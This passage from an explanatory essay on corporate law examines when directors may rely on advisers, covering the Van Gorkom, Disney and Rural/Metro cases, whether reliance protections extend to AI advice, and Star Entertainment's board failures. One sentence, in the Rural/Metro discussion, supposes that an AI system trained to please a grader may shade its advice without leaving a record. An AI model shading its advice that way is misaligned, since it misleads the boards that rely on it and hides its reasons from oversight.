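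Demoulas proved at trial that he was a good operator and that the directors had not removed him because of problems with the business, but he still lost. The judge found that the directors had acted in good faith and had rationally concluded that his conduct threatened the company, and so did not need to decide whether dismissing a successful chief executive was the best choice. Demoulas had accused the directors of disloyalty, and the ruling did not depend on how well they had prepared. The case is therefore better evidence of how little a court examines the merits of a decision than of how much directors must read before making one.

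### When directors may rely on someone else

Trans Union's directors also argued that section 141(e) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*) entitled them to rely on what Van Gorkom, Romans and the lawyer had told them. Directors who meet its conditions are "fully protected", so they are not liable merely because the information they relied on turns out to be wrong.

The protection covers reliance "in good faith", so it does not extend to a director who knows that a forecast is false or to one who never used it. The court in *Van Gorkom* added that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance".

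The provision then lists whom directors may rely on. They can use the company's records and whatever its officers, employees or board committees present to it. In the factory example, this would cover management's paper. Directors can also rely on "any other person", such as a banker, lawyer or engineer, but only under two further conditions. (Whether an AI system can count as such a person is a separate question.)

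One condition is that the director "reasonably believes" the matter to be within the adviser's "professional or expert competence". An honest belief is not enough if no sensible director would share it. Directors could reasonably rely on an engineering firm's advice about a factory's foundations, but probably not on its advice about demand for the factory's products.

The other condition is that the adviser was chosen "with reasonable care by or on behalf of the corporation". The board can leave the search to managers or a committee, but someone should check that the adviser is qualified and has no stake in the answer.

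Trans Union's directors failed at an earlier step. The court accepted that an oral statement by an officer can be a report, but Van Gorkom was describing an agreement he had not read, and Romans's study did not address what the company was worth. The directors could have relied on their chairman's opinion of the price if it had a sound basis, but they would have learned that it didn't if they had asked him where the $55 came from.

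Disney's directors approved an employment contract for Michael Ovitz, the company's new president, with help from an expert on executive pay. Ovitz left after little more than a year with about $130 million, and nobody had calculated for the board what an early departure would cost. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court held that to defeat a board's claim that it relied on an expert, shareholders must set out specific facts that would prove at least one of six things. The table applies them to the factory.

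| What the shareholders must show | An example from the factory decision |
|---|---|
| The directors did not in fact rely on the expert | The consultant's demand forecast arrived after the vote |
| They did not rely in good faith | They knew that the forecast was wrong and cited it anyway |
| They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence | The forecast came from the firm that designed the building |
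| Nobody chose the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame | The chief executive proposed a friend's firm, and no director asked about its record |
| The directors overlooked something so obvious that this was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised | Nobody asked what would happen if the largest customer left |
| The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud | The company paid £200 million for a site that no sensible business would want |

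An error by the expert is not on the list. Directors could also avoid all six grounds without being able to explain the expert's reasoning. They would then keep their legal protection but fail the working test of meaningful judgment. The fifth ground comes closest to requiring directors to think for themselves, but it covers only obvious gaps. The Disney directors eventually won, after a trial and another appeal.

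### The banker's letter

Section 141(e) gives boards a good reason to hire an investment bank before selling a company. In a fairness opinion, usually a short letter, the bank states that the price is fair to shareholders "from a financial point of view". Its staff normally take the directors through the calculations behind the opinion. A price can be fair in this sense even if another buyer would pay more.

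The court in *Van Gorkom* wrote that the law required neither a fairness opinion nor an outside valuation, and that insiders are often better placed to gather the relevant information. But boards and their lawyers could see that Trans Union's directors had lost because they had no valuation. Fairness opinions soon became routine, since a bank's letter put a valuation on the record and gave directors an expert to rely on.

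Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song tested what the letters achieve in *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (2009). In their sample of mergers, 80% of the companies being bought and 37% of the buyers had an opinion. Opinions for the companies being bought did not affect deal outcomes. Buyers with an opinion paid lower premiums, which suggests that the bankers' work sometimes helped them negotiate. But investors reacted worse to these buyers' announcements, with returns 2.3 percentage points lower than for buyers without an opinion.

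Boards may be more likely to ask for a letter when they already doubt a deal, so the deal's weakness, rather than the letter, could explain some of the poor reaction. Either way, the study gives little support to the idea that a fairness opinion protects the shareholders of a company being sold, the group that Trans Union's board had failed.

Banks also have a reason to find a price fair, because much of their pay usually depends on the sale going through. Rural/Metro's board had two banks, a committee and written valuations. If the ruling in *Van Gorkom* had improved directors' judgment, that board should have noticed that its main adviser had other interests.

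### Rural/Metro's main adviser

Rural/Metro ran ambulances and private fire services in 22 American states. In December 2010 Emergency Medical Services (EMS), the parent company of its largest competitor, announced that it was considering its options, and private equity firms began preparing bids. Rural's board asked a committee of three directors to hire advisers and study whether Rural should stay independent, sell itself or combine with the competitor. The committee chose RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank owned by the Royal Bank of Canada, as its main adviser.

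The committee knew that RBC had one conflict of interest: it hoped to lend money to whoever bought Rural, an arrangement bankers call staple financing. The committee's lawyer advised the directors to be especially vigilant and to consider a second bank that would not lend to the buyer, so they also hired Moelis. RBC did not tell the directors that it planned to use its work for Rural to win lending business from the bidders for EMS. The Delaware Supreme Court described and upheld these findings by the trial judge in *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2015).

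RBC had more to gain from lending than from a higher sale price. RBC and Moelis were to share 1% of the deal's value up to a price of $16 a share and 3% of anything above that, with 60% going to RBC. On the roughly 22 million shares for which the court later awarded damages, an extra dollar a share above $16 would have brought shareholders $22 million and RBC about $400,000. RBC hoped to earn up to $55 million from lending in the two deals.

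RBC ran Rural's auction at the same time as the EMS auction, which suited its lending plans but made it hard for private equity firms to bid for both, as several of them said. In January, J.P. Morgan advised Rural's chief executive to carry on with the company's growth plan and let the market settle before selling. The chief executive passed this advice only to the committee's chairman and RBC's lead banker. The full board did not meet between 8 December and 15 March.

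Warburg Pincus, a private equity firm, bid $17 a share in March 2011. While RBC was supposed to be negotiating a higher price, its senior bankers were still asking Warburg for a part in financing the purchase. They also offered to lend $65 million to another company that Warburg owned. Warburg learned through back-channel contact with Rural's bankers that the board was split, and its lead negotiator concluded that another 25 cents would probably be enough. Warburg raised its offer to $17.25 and borrowed from banks other than RBC.

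### A valuation that changed over a weekend

RBC had given the committee a valuation in December when it applied for the job, and the board did not receive another until the day it voted. On the Saturday before the vote, RBC's bankers revised their analysis in ways that made Warburg's offer look better.

One of their methods compared Rural with similar companies that had already changed hands. Bankers divide the price of each earlier sale by that company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. They then apply the resulting multiple to the company they are valuing:

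price per share = (multiple × earnings − net debt) ÷ number of shares.

| RBC's figures | Earlier draft | Version for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest multiple from earlier sales | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Lowest price per share, on management's earnings figures | $15.49 | $11.54 |
| Range of prices, on "consensus" earnings figures | $13.31–$19.15 | $8.19–$16.71 |
| "Consensus" earnings for 2010 | $76.5 million | $69.8 million |
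| Range of prices from forecasts of future cash flow | $16.49–$21.35 | $16.28–$21.07 |

Cutting the multiple by 16% took 25% off the lowest price, because the company's debt stayed the same. In the "consensus" version, RBC also used lower earnings, which pushed the whole range below Warburg's $17.25. These earnings were Rural's reported results, without the adjustment for one-off costs that analysts generally made, and the trial judge found that they did not represent a consensus of Wall Street analysts.

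The new low multiple came from the 2004 sale of Rural's competitor, which RBC had earlier dismissed as a guide. In December RBC had valued that competitor at no less than 8 times earnings, and it had maintained throughout that Rural was the better business. When the lead banker saw the discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis, he wrote to his colleagues, "I thought we were going to try to reduce dcf?" One member of RBC's own fairness committee could not log in to see the revised document and approved it without reading it.

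Rural/Metro's directors received the valuations at 9:42 p.m. on Sunday 27 March and met at 11 p.m. RBC told them that the price was fair, and they approved the sale after midnight. They had far more written material than Trans Union's directors, but little more time to consider it.

### Who paid for the conflict

Before the trial, Rural's directors agreed to settle for $6.6 million and Moelis for $5 million. RBC went to trial, and in March 2014 the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Rural Metro Corporation Stockholders Litigation* (2014) held it liable for aiding and abetting the directors' breaches of duty. That October the judge, Travis Laster, who later decided the Market Basket case, valued the shareholders' loss at $4.17 a share, or $91.3 million. He held RBC responsible for 83% of it, or $75.8 million.

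The business judgment rule did not protect Rural's directors. When a board sells control of a company, Delaware courts ask whether it acted reasonably to get the best price, a stricter test named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. The judge found that Rural's board had failed to supervise the sale or learn what the company was worth. Disinterested directors would still have owed damages only if they had been grossly negligent, but an adviser could be liable for knowingly causing a board to act unreasonably. RBC argued that it could not be liable for a breach when the company's charter excused the directors from damages. The Supreme Court disagreed, so the section 102(b)(7) protection covered careless directors but not their adviser.

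The judge found several directors disloyal as well as careless, according to *Delaware Chancery Court Finds Duty of Loyalty Breach* (2014), a note from the law firm Simpson Thacher. No charter can excuse disloyalty. The committee's chairman ran a hedge fund that wanted to cash in its 12% stake. The chief executive opposed a sale until the chairman and another director gave him a poor performance review, and he then stood to keep his job under the new owner.

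The damages are debatable. The judge's figure implies that Rural was worth $21.42 a share, yet no one outbid Warburg in the months after the announcement, and the company was bankrupt by the end of 2013. On the lack of a higher bid, the Supreme Court noted that the process had kept the most likely bidders away and that shareholders had voted without knowing of RBC's conflicts. The bankruptcy is weaker evidence than it looks, because damages depended on Rural's value when the board sold it, and by 2013 the company had spent two years under new owners who had financed the purchase with debt.

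### What the board could have noticed

The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in November 2015 and said that directors who rely on an adviser must be active and reasonably informed, which includes identifying and responding to conflicts of interest. They do not have to investigate their advisers constantly, but because the adviser may be the only one who knows about a conflict, the board should require it to disclose relevant facts throughout the job, and can write this into the contract. Accepting one conflict, as Rural's board did with staple financing, does not give the adviser permission to act against the board.

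The trial judge had called financial advisers "gatekeepers", but the Supreme Court declined to adopt the word because a bank's duties depend mainly on the contract it negotiates with the board. Directors therefore cannot assume that a bank is watching over the whole process for them. Hiring a second bank, Moelis, did not solve the problem. Moelis also earned most of its fee only if Rural was sold, and it too changed its valuation in ways that made the price look better, although the judge did not examine why. A second opinion adds little if the same incentive pushes both advisers in the same direction.

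RBC's hidden plan, which the board had not found, came to light in the lawsuit, when the shareholders' lawyers obtained the bank's internal emails and questioned its bankers under oath. The judgment came almost three years after the sale. Under questioning, Rural's chief executive could not recall any conversation with RBC, in the first six weeks of its work, about the bank's efforts to secure lending business from potential buyers. The emails were damaging because the bankers had written down what they wanted. An AI system trained to please a grader may also shade its advice, but it might leave no such record of why.

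The minutes of Rural's March board meeting described detailed oversight by the committee and frequent communication. The judge called this account false, because the record showed only two formal committee meetings during the auction. He wrote that the minutes "have the feel of a document drafted in anticipation of litigation". If boards learned from *Van Gorkom* to leave a good record, Rural's board did so without supervising the sale any better. One lawsuit cannot show how common this is, since boards that question their advisers well seldom end up in court over it. The paperwork did help the judge, though, because RBC had put its valuations in writing and he could compare the drafts and see the numbers fall.

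The directors could have found some warning signs without reading anyone's emails. On 14 February 2011 the private equity firm that won the EMS auction named RBC among its lenders in a press release. RBC's contract with Rural also said, in general terms, that the bank might finance buyers of similar companies. Neither document showed that RBC was using Rural to win that business, but either could have prompted a director to ask what else the bank was working on.

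The three committee members also had RBC's December presentation. One of them could have compared it with the March version and asked why the competitor's value had fallen from at least 8 times its earnings to 6.3 times. A director could have asked that without suspecting a conflict or knowing how to value an ambulance company, but he would have needed the papers earlier than 9:42 on a Sunday night, when they arrived.

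## Whether the law protects a board that follows an AI system's advice

No court appears to have decided whether the laws that protect directors who rely on advisers also cover a board that follows an AI system's advice. Lawmakers wrote those laws when a board's advisers were people or firms. In the Rural/Metro case, the shareholders' lawyers could question RBC's bankers under oath about their valuation, which they could not have done with an AI system.

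As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled even on the related claim that directors had failed to oversee a company's AI risks, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Two judgments from earlier in 2026 come close to the question. A Delaware court found that the chief executive of the games publisher Krafton had followed ChatGPT's advice, but that dispute was about a contract. An Australian judge commented on directors' use of AI in a case about the casino company Star Entertainment, but the case was decided on other issues. For now, the best guides are the wording of the statutes, the older cases on human advisers, and what judges and scholars have written outside court.

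### One price from three sources

Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy a smaller competitor, and an AI system recommends paying $300 million. The system multiplied the competitor's annual earnings of $30 million by ten, in line with recent sales of similar companies. The board approves the price. A year later the manufacturer discovers that $6 million of those earnings was a one-off insurance payout, which a careful valuer would have left out. Ten times the remaining $24 million is $240 million, so the manufacturer paid $60 million too much. Its shareholders sue the directors.

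The recommendation could have reached the board in three ways. The finance chief might have used an AI system to draft her report, the company's bank might have used one to produce its valuation, or a director might have asked a chatbot the night before the meeting and read its answer to the others.

The directors have two possible, independent defences. The business judgment rule requires them to have been adequately informed, from any source. The reliance protection covers them if they relied on wrong information from someone the statute lists. A board that read the competitor's accounts, questioned management and also consulted a chatbot may not need the reliance protection. It matters most to directors who had little reason other than the advice to approve the price.

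Each statute sets its own conditions. The wording below comes from the Delaware Code, California's code as reproduced in Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 309*, and Australia's Corporations Act.

| | Delaware, section 141(e) | California, section 309 | Australia, section 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside the company | Officers and employees | Officers or employees whom the director believes to be reliable and competent | Employees whom the director believes, on reasonable grounds, to be reliable and competent; officers and other directors acting within their authority |
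| Outside advisers | Any other person, on matters the director reasonably believes to be within that person's competence | Lawyers, independent accountants or "other persons", on matters the director believes to be within their competence | A professional adviser or expert, on matters the director believes, on reasonable grounds, to be within that person's competence |
| Choosing an outside adviser | The company must use reasonable care | No separate condition | No separate condition |
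| What the director must do | Rely in good faith | Act in good faith and with care, "including reasonable inquiry" | Rely in good faith, after making an independent assessment |
| Effect | The director is "fully protected" | The director is entitled to rely | A court presumes that the reliance was reasonable, unless someone proves otherwise |

Australia's provision requires the most of directors and gives them the least protection. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, examined it in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Harold Ford Memorial Lecture he gave at Melbourne Law School in May. The lecture is not legally binding, but it is the fullest account yet of how a senior judge might approach the subject.

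### The finance chief's report

Directors are safest when they get an AI system's figure in the chief financial officer's report. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law covers what officers present to the board, however they prepared it. The company does not have to select the chief financial officer separately as an adviser, because she already works there.

The weak point in the directors' defence is how much the finance chief checked the AI system's work. Trans Union's directors could not rely on their chairman's account of the merger agreement because he had not read it. A finance chief who pastes in an AI system's valuation of a competitor without comparing it with the competitor's accounts knows little more about it than the directors. If they know she hasn't checked it, they will struggle to show good faith. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that boards' reliance on officers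 or vendors for a company's AI systems must be informed, and that boards should reassess it periodically. By that standard, directors who had accepted her AI-assisted reports for two years without asking how she checks them would be in a weaker position than directors who had asked once and received a sensible answer.

Australian directors need reasonable grounds for believing that the finance chief is competent, and Bell suggests that her competence may have to include the ability to use AI responsibly. She may be excellent at valuing companies without knowing that a language model can invent a figure. Bell therefore thinks it prudent for boards to require managers to report whether they used AI, how they obtained and verified the information, and whether they consider it reliable. In the example, the finance chief might have opened the accounts and found the payout if she had had to describe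 her checks.

Different rules apply if the board hands her the decision itself, for instance by authorising her to agree any price up to $320 million. Section 198D of the Corporations Act lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Under section 190, they are then responsible for what the delegate does as if they had done it themselves. They avoid that responsibility only if they believed on reasonable grounds, at all times, that she would use the power in line with directors' duties. They must also have believed, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, that she was reliable and competent, after making any inquiry the circumstances called for.

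An AI system is not a person under the Act, so the board cannot delegate the decision on price to it directly. Bell asks whether the result is the same when the board delegates the decision to an employee who simply lets the AI system do the job. That might be, in substance, a delegation to the AI system, for which section 190 offers no protection. He leaves the question open. The directors could reasonably argue that the finance chief used her power badly but kept it, because she could still have rejected the figure and had to answer for it. On that view, a court would ask whether the board had good grounds to trust her, as it would with any other careless delegate.

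### The bank's valuation

Unlike an AI system, a bank is a legal person, and valuing companies is part of its business. If the board chose the bank carefully, the statutory conditions look easy to meet, but the bank's use of AI makes two of them harder.

One issue is competence. A large bank that has tested its system against hundreds of past sales can reasonably claim that the system's valuations fall within its expertise. A small advisory firm that bought a subscription last month may know how to value companies but not how its new software goes wrong. Bell reads section 189 as requiring a person to give or prepare the advice, though that person may use AI. A bank that forwards a machine's output has literally "given" it to the board, but it is much less clear that the output is professional advice if no professional has judged it. The directors could find out whether one did by asking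 who at the bank checked the $30 million figure.

Independence also matters. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act Age*, Montagnani and Passador (2026), two law scholars at Bocconi University, point to the 2011 Del Monte case, in which a Delaware court faulted directors for relying on conflicted financial advisers without questioning them properly. They expect courts to demand similar diligence about AI systems, especially when the vendor's commercial interests differ from the company's. They also want directors to disclose any influence over such a system or benefit from it, such as shares in the software firm.

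The bank's interests matter at least as much as the vendor's. RBC's staff made Warburg's offer look better by editing their valuation over a weekend, and the judge could compare the drafts because they survived. A bank that earns its fee only when a deal closes could get the same result by changing its instructions to an AI system, running it ten times and presenting the answer most favorable to the deal, and each run would look like neutral analysis. A board can guard against this by requiring the bank, in its contract, to keep and disclose every run.

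If a bank's valuation is wrong, the shareholders can question the bank and, if it knowingly misled the board, sue it. That accountability is a large part of what the board pays for, which a chatbot subscription does not include.

### The director's chatbot

A commentary on Mondaq argues that an AI system is not a "person" capable of professional judgment or legal responsibility under Delaware's provision, so a board must rely on the people who use and validate the system. That fits the text, which refers to a person "who" has been selected for a professional or expert competence. On this reading, a director who asks a chatbot herself has no such person to rely on.

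California's wording gives directors slightly more room to claim protection when they rely on AI. According to a note on JD Supra, the state's corporations code defines "person" so loosely that a director could argue AI is one. The director would then need only to believe that the valuation was within the system's expert competence. The note reads more as a complaint about drafting than as advice to clients. Even if the argument succeeded, the director would still have to make the "reasonable inquiry" that section 309 demands, and asking a chatbot a single question would hardly meet that requirement.

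Two other arguments look no more promising. The company that makes the chatbot is a legal person, so a director might say she relied on the company. But it did not value the competitor or agree to advise the board, and nobody chose it for its knowledge of manufacturing businesses. She might instead point out that section 141(e) also covers "the records of the corporation". That could work for figures an automated system routinely keeps, such as monthly sales, but an answer a chatbot wrote on her phone last night would be hard to describe as a company record.

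The selection condition is a separate problem in Delaware, because someone must choose the adviser with reasonable care on the company's behalf. If the board had tested several systems and approved one, directors could at least show care, but the system would still not be a person. Bell distinguishes systems that a company builds or configures, with control over the data, from public ones such as ChatGPT, which may have greater risks of poor data and weak security.

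Legislators could settle the matter by adding AI systems to the list, with conditions. Bell sees no move in Australia to change the Corporations Act because of AI. New Zealand's Law Commission is due to report on directors' duties in 2027, and the law firm Simpson Grierson expects the report to cover AI.

Without the reliance protection, the director falls back on the business judgment rule. According to the State of Delaware, courts generally consider how much time directors had, what information they reviewed, how critically they reviewed it and whether they sought expert advice. A board that spent a month on the acquisition would do well on most of these points, even if one director had consulted a chatbot. A board whose only valuation came from the chatbot would resemble Trans Union's, except that it would have a detailed document. That document might even hurt the directors, since anyone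 could check the $30 million figure in it.

Most Delaware directors would not pay damages for honest carelessness, because their company's charter excuses it. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, considers a board whose AI-devised strategy ruins the company. It concludes that the directors might have good defences but that defending the claim could be expensive. Companies usually promise to cover such costs and buy insurance against them.

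### Whether the directors made a decision

Whatever the adviser's status, protection can fail if the director doesn't meet the conditions of the business judgment rule. Australia's version, section 180(2) of the Corporations Act, protects a director only if she makes the judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose, with no material personal interest in it. She must also inform herself to the extent she reasonably believes appropriate, and rationally believe that the judgment is in the company's best interests. Bell notes that, on current authority, the director must prove that she met these conditions. In Delaware, whoever challenges the decision must prove that the equivalent conditions were not met.

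Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could use this defence, and he relies on two earlier rulings. In a case involving Jodee Rich, a founder of the failed telecoms company One.Tel, the judge held that a director must consciously decide to act or not to act, so neglecting a matter does not count as a business judgment. In a case involving United Petroleum, the judge held that a belief is rational if it rests on reasoning, even unconvincing reasoning, but not if no arguable reasoning supports it. Bell also cites the law professor Andrew Godwin, who argues that the rational belief must be the director's own.

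This standard is easy to meet, and it would protect many mediocre decisions. A director who approved the $300 million price because the competitor's warehouses would halve delivery times has a reason, even if it is a poor one, but a director who can only say that the system recommended the price does not.

An intermediate case is a director who says she followed the system because its valuations had been closer to the eventual sale price than the bank's in 40 earlier deals. She did not work out the price herself, but she reasoned about which source to trust, as directors do when they follow an engineer's advice. Bell's phrase about a director who "simply adopts" a recommendation does not clearly cover her. Her belief ought to count as rational, and it could also meet the working test of meaningful human judgment. Few boards could offer such evidence, though, because few have a record of 40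 comparable deals.

Bell mostly leaves such questions unanswered because they might come before him in court. He asks whether a director with only a rudimentary knowledge of AI is failing in her duty of care. He asks whether directors may ask an AI system what is in the company's best interests, and whether they must first know what data it uses and how it measures those interests. A system that counted only returns to shareholders might recommend buying a competitor and closing its factory, although the directors would have given weight to the town that depends on the factory. He also asks whether boards should keep their prompt history, and whether a company that failed to disclose important information to investors could defend itself by showing that it had consulted an AI program.

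Delaware's statute supports a similar argument, although it does not use the word "judgment". It provides that the board manages the company's business or directs its management, and section 141(e) protects directors who rely on others in performing their duties. In *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, the German law professor Katja Langenbucher (2024) infers from these provisions that a board must engage with the advice it receives and take responsibility for the resulting decision.

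### Advice that nobody can question

When a bank values a company at ten times its earnings, directors can ask why and question the answer. Langenbucher argues that corporate law depends on this kind of conversation. The law expects directors to choose tools such as spreadsheets carefully and use them properly, and to question human experts. In her view, an AI system is neither this kind of tool nor an expert, because directors cannot tell how it reached its answer or have a real dialogue with it, however conversational it seems.

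Her example is a company preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. A conventional model predicts the share price from a known relationship, such as the one between similar companies' profitability and their market value. A machine-learning system might find that hours of sunshine or the number of coffee shops around the stock exchange also improve the prediction. If the system is opaque, the directors won't know that these factors influenced the prediction. If it lists its factors, a convincing list may distract them from a mistake elsewhere. The directors would also want to know why a factor affects the price, but the system has found only that the two tend to move together.

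German courts explicitly require directors to question expert advice before relying on it. In a case that Langenbucher describes, a company's executive directors issued new shares under a plan proposed by a member of its supervisory board, who was a partner in the law firm handling the work. The courts later declared the plan illegal. The executives said they had relied on the firm in good faith, but the court held that they should have used their own knowledge and experience to check whether the advice was plausible.

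*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) answers this objection. It argues that Delaware's law on board oversight requires directors to make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise a machine-learning system, given that it is opaque and makes mistakes, but does not require them to understand how the model works inside. The argument concerns systems that monitor a company for years, which gives directors time to validate them. A board that consults an AI system about a single acquisition does not have that time.

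But directors cannot observe a banker's reasoning either. The reasons RBC gave Rural/Metro's board were not the ones in its emails, and the directors could have caught the bank misleading them by comparing figures. In the acquisition example, a director who knows nothing about the AI system can still trace the $30 million to the competitor's accounts and compare the multiple of ten with a list of recent sales. Unlike the prediction systems in Langenbucher's example, current language models can lay out a valuation line by line, with a source for each input. A model's account of its reasoning may not be how it reached the answer, but this matters less if someone can check each step of the calculation.

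The objection is much stronger when directors have no calculation to check. Suppose the price depends on an AI prediction, based on thousands of past mergers, that 85% of the competitor's customers will stay. Directors can compare the prediction with what they know about those customers, as the German test requires, or ask how often such predictions have come true. The experiments on physicians suggest that an explanation from the system may not help.

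Langenbucher doesn't want the law to forbid such advice, because she thinks a ban would deprive boards of a powerful tool. She suggests that directors' duties, and the courts' scrutiny, should depend on how far the decision is a business judgment and how much of its core comes from the AI system. A board plainly owns the decision to pursue a new product if the system only suggested the idea, but it is doubtful that a board owns the decision to appoint a director because the system named that person. On this scale, a board that used AI to find the competitor and then worked out its own price would be safer than one that found the competitor itself and used the system's price.

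### Whether directors must use AI

Suppose instead that the directors used no AI, and the finance chief missed a note about the insurance payout on page 212 of the competitor's accounts. If any good AI system would have found the note within minutes, shareholders could argue that the board was poorly informed because it had not used one.

Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, think the law is moving toward expecting directors to use AI. Directors must inform themselves before deciding, and German law requires "appropriate" information. As AI systems become cheaper and more accurate, directors will find it harder to justify deciding without them, until a decision made without AI may no longer count as reasonably informed. They call this the "AI judgment rule". They add, more speculatively, that courts might expect directors to use AI to correct their own biases,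 such as noticing only evidence that supports what they already think.

Patrick O'Malley, whom Bell quotes at length, goes further. He expects protection under the business judgment rule to depend increasingly on whether the board used every generative AI tool that could have added value. Bell replies that this may well be too prescriptive, because boards often decide under time pressure and need to ask whether they have enough reliable information, not whether they have consulted everything available. But he adds that directors may increasingly benefit from asking whether they have used suitable AI programs to check their beliefs, especially when a decision involves a lot of data.

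Helleringer and Möslein limit their rule in several ways. A board may weigh the cost of more information against its benefit, although they think courts can review that decision. AI is most useful when there is plenty of relevant data and the future resembles the past, and much less useful after an unprecedented political crisis. They cite research in which 70% of the variation in executives' performance remained unexplained, so a board hiring a chief executive has to rely partly on other grounds. Their evidence that AI improves business decisions is thin. It includes a 189% rise in sales that Coca-Cola reported after data-driven marketing. That figure can't refer to the company's total sales, and it is of little use to a board considering an acquisition.

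The experiments better support the proposed duty, since people generally did better with AI help than without it. But a duty to consult AI would come sooner in some places than others. Delaware directors breach their duty of care only through gross negligence. Fewer than half of the directors in PwC's surveys report using AI in their oversight role, so failing to use it is hardly reckless. Australia's section 180(1) holds directors to the standard of a reasonable person in their position, so a practice that most careful boards had adopted could become a legal expectation much earlier there.

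*AI at the board table*, a note by the law firm Lander & Rogers, describes how directors may lose legal protection if they defer to AI, and may one day lose it if they ignore AI. Directors can satisfy both demands by consulting a system and then deciding for themselves, but the two risks together change their incentives. If a chatbot values the competitor at $240 million and the board pays $300 million because it wants the patents, the shareholders' lawyers will have a dated document recommending the lower price. A cautious director might follow the system's advice to be safe, or avoid asking for it. Boards might also run AI valuations mainly to have them on file, as they began collecting fairness opinions after the Trans Union case.

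### Why courts defer, and what the EU's AI Act adds

Montagnani and Passador see a deeper problem behind the disagreement about tools and experts. They argue that courts leave business decisions alone because those decisions are the directors' own, even when they turn out to be wrong. If an opaque system effectively sets the price, the decision is no longer the directors' own, and the reason for deferring to them weakens. Montagnani and Passador want to keep the business judgment rule and do not propose new duties. They think courts should continue to defer where AI informs the directors' judgment, but not where it replaces that judgment.

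Authorship is only one of the reasons courts defer. The State of Delaware explains the gross negligence standard by the interests of shareholders, who would not want directors to avoid worthwhile risks for fear of a judge's hindsight. Judges are also poorly placed to value companies. Both reasons still apply when a board uses AI, and a judge would find it no easier to say what the competitor was worth. The argument is stronger on responsibility. The law entrusts directors with other people's money because they must answer for their choices, and a director who cannot explain a choice is poorly suited to that trust.

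Montagnani and Passador base their argument on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to risk. It requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep records, assess risks and arrange human oversight. They warn that these duties may become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which companies produce checklists and audit trails while nobody examines the decision. Rural/Metro's minutes, which falsely described detailed oversight, show that boards can do this without AI. But Montagnani and Passador's own remedies include records of deliberation, formal reviews and audit trails, which a board could also produce as ritual. A judge would still have to find out whether any director had used them to question the price.

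Article 14 of the Act addresses automation bias. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article links particularly to systems that make recommendations for people to decide on. This is close to the working test of meaningful human judgment, but Article 14 does not require anyone to state their reasons, and being able to reject a recommendation does not ensure that people will think about it.

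Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, would rarely apply to a board's use of AI. Montagnani and Passador accept that the Act does not regulate boards directly, and its oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but valuing companies and advising on acquisitions are not on the list. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. After that, a company in the EU that uses AI to rank candidates for chief executive will probably have to arrange the oversight that Article 14 describes, but the article will not apply if its board asks a chatbot what to pay for a competitor.

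## Star Entertainment: unmanageable board papers and AI summaries

Star Entertainment's directors received hundreds of pages before each board meeting, but the chief executive did not tell them what he knew about the casino group's largest gambling customer. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces company law, sued eight current and former directors and three other executives. *The role of AI in corporate governance*, a note by the law firm Clayton Utz (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), describes the Federal Court's ruling of 5 March 2026 in *ASIC v Bekier* as the first in Australia to discuss how directors use AI. The events in the case took place between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so no AI summary misled anyone at Star. But the court record is detailed enough to work out what an AI summary would have changed.

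### What the executives knew

Casinos use junket operators to bring in wealthy gamblers. The operator often lends the gamblers money and settles their debts, so the casino may not know where the money came from. Star's largest operator was Suncity, run by Alvin Chau. Suncity's gamblers turned over about A$2.1 billion at Star in the 2017 financial year and A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Suncity had its own gaming room at Star, called Salon 95.

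*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (Lee, 2026), the court's second judgment, sets out what reached the board and when. By 16 May 2018 the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, knew of alarming facts in an internal email about Suncity. On 10 July he received the full version of a report by the accounting firm KPMG, which showed that Star did not ask where junket operators and their funders got their money. The board met on 26 July. Its papers contained one piece of written information about Suncity and Salon 95, a reference in Bekier's own report for May.

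Justice Michael Lee, who wrote both judgments, found that a reasonable chief executive would have told the board about the email's contents by that meeting and recommended suspending business with Suncity until Star had satisfactory information about its honesty. By August 2019 Bekier knew that Chau had been refused a visa, and newspapers were reporting allegations about Suncity and Crown, a rival casino company. Bekier replied "Why not?" when a journalist asked why Star still dealt with Suncity.

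The other part of the case concerned China UnionPay, a payment card network that prohibited gambling with its cards. Star let customers gamble with the cards and disguised the payments as hotel and other expenses. After its bank asked about the transactions, Star sent a reply in November 2019 that Lee called "badly misleading". Paula Martin, Star's chief lawyer and company secretary, had approved the reply. The following March, Bekier read a letter stating that the transactions had nothing to do with gambling. He accepted at trial that he knew this was false, but he had not asked to see what else Star had told the bank.

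Lee held that Bekier and Martin had breached their duty of care by failing to inform the board of serious risks and to act on those risks themselves. Telling Bekier was no defence for Martin. As company secretary, she reported directly to the chair and was the person best placed to correct misleading board papers. *Section 180 in action*, the law firm Mallesons' account of the ruling, explains that she had to speak up to the chair and the board.

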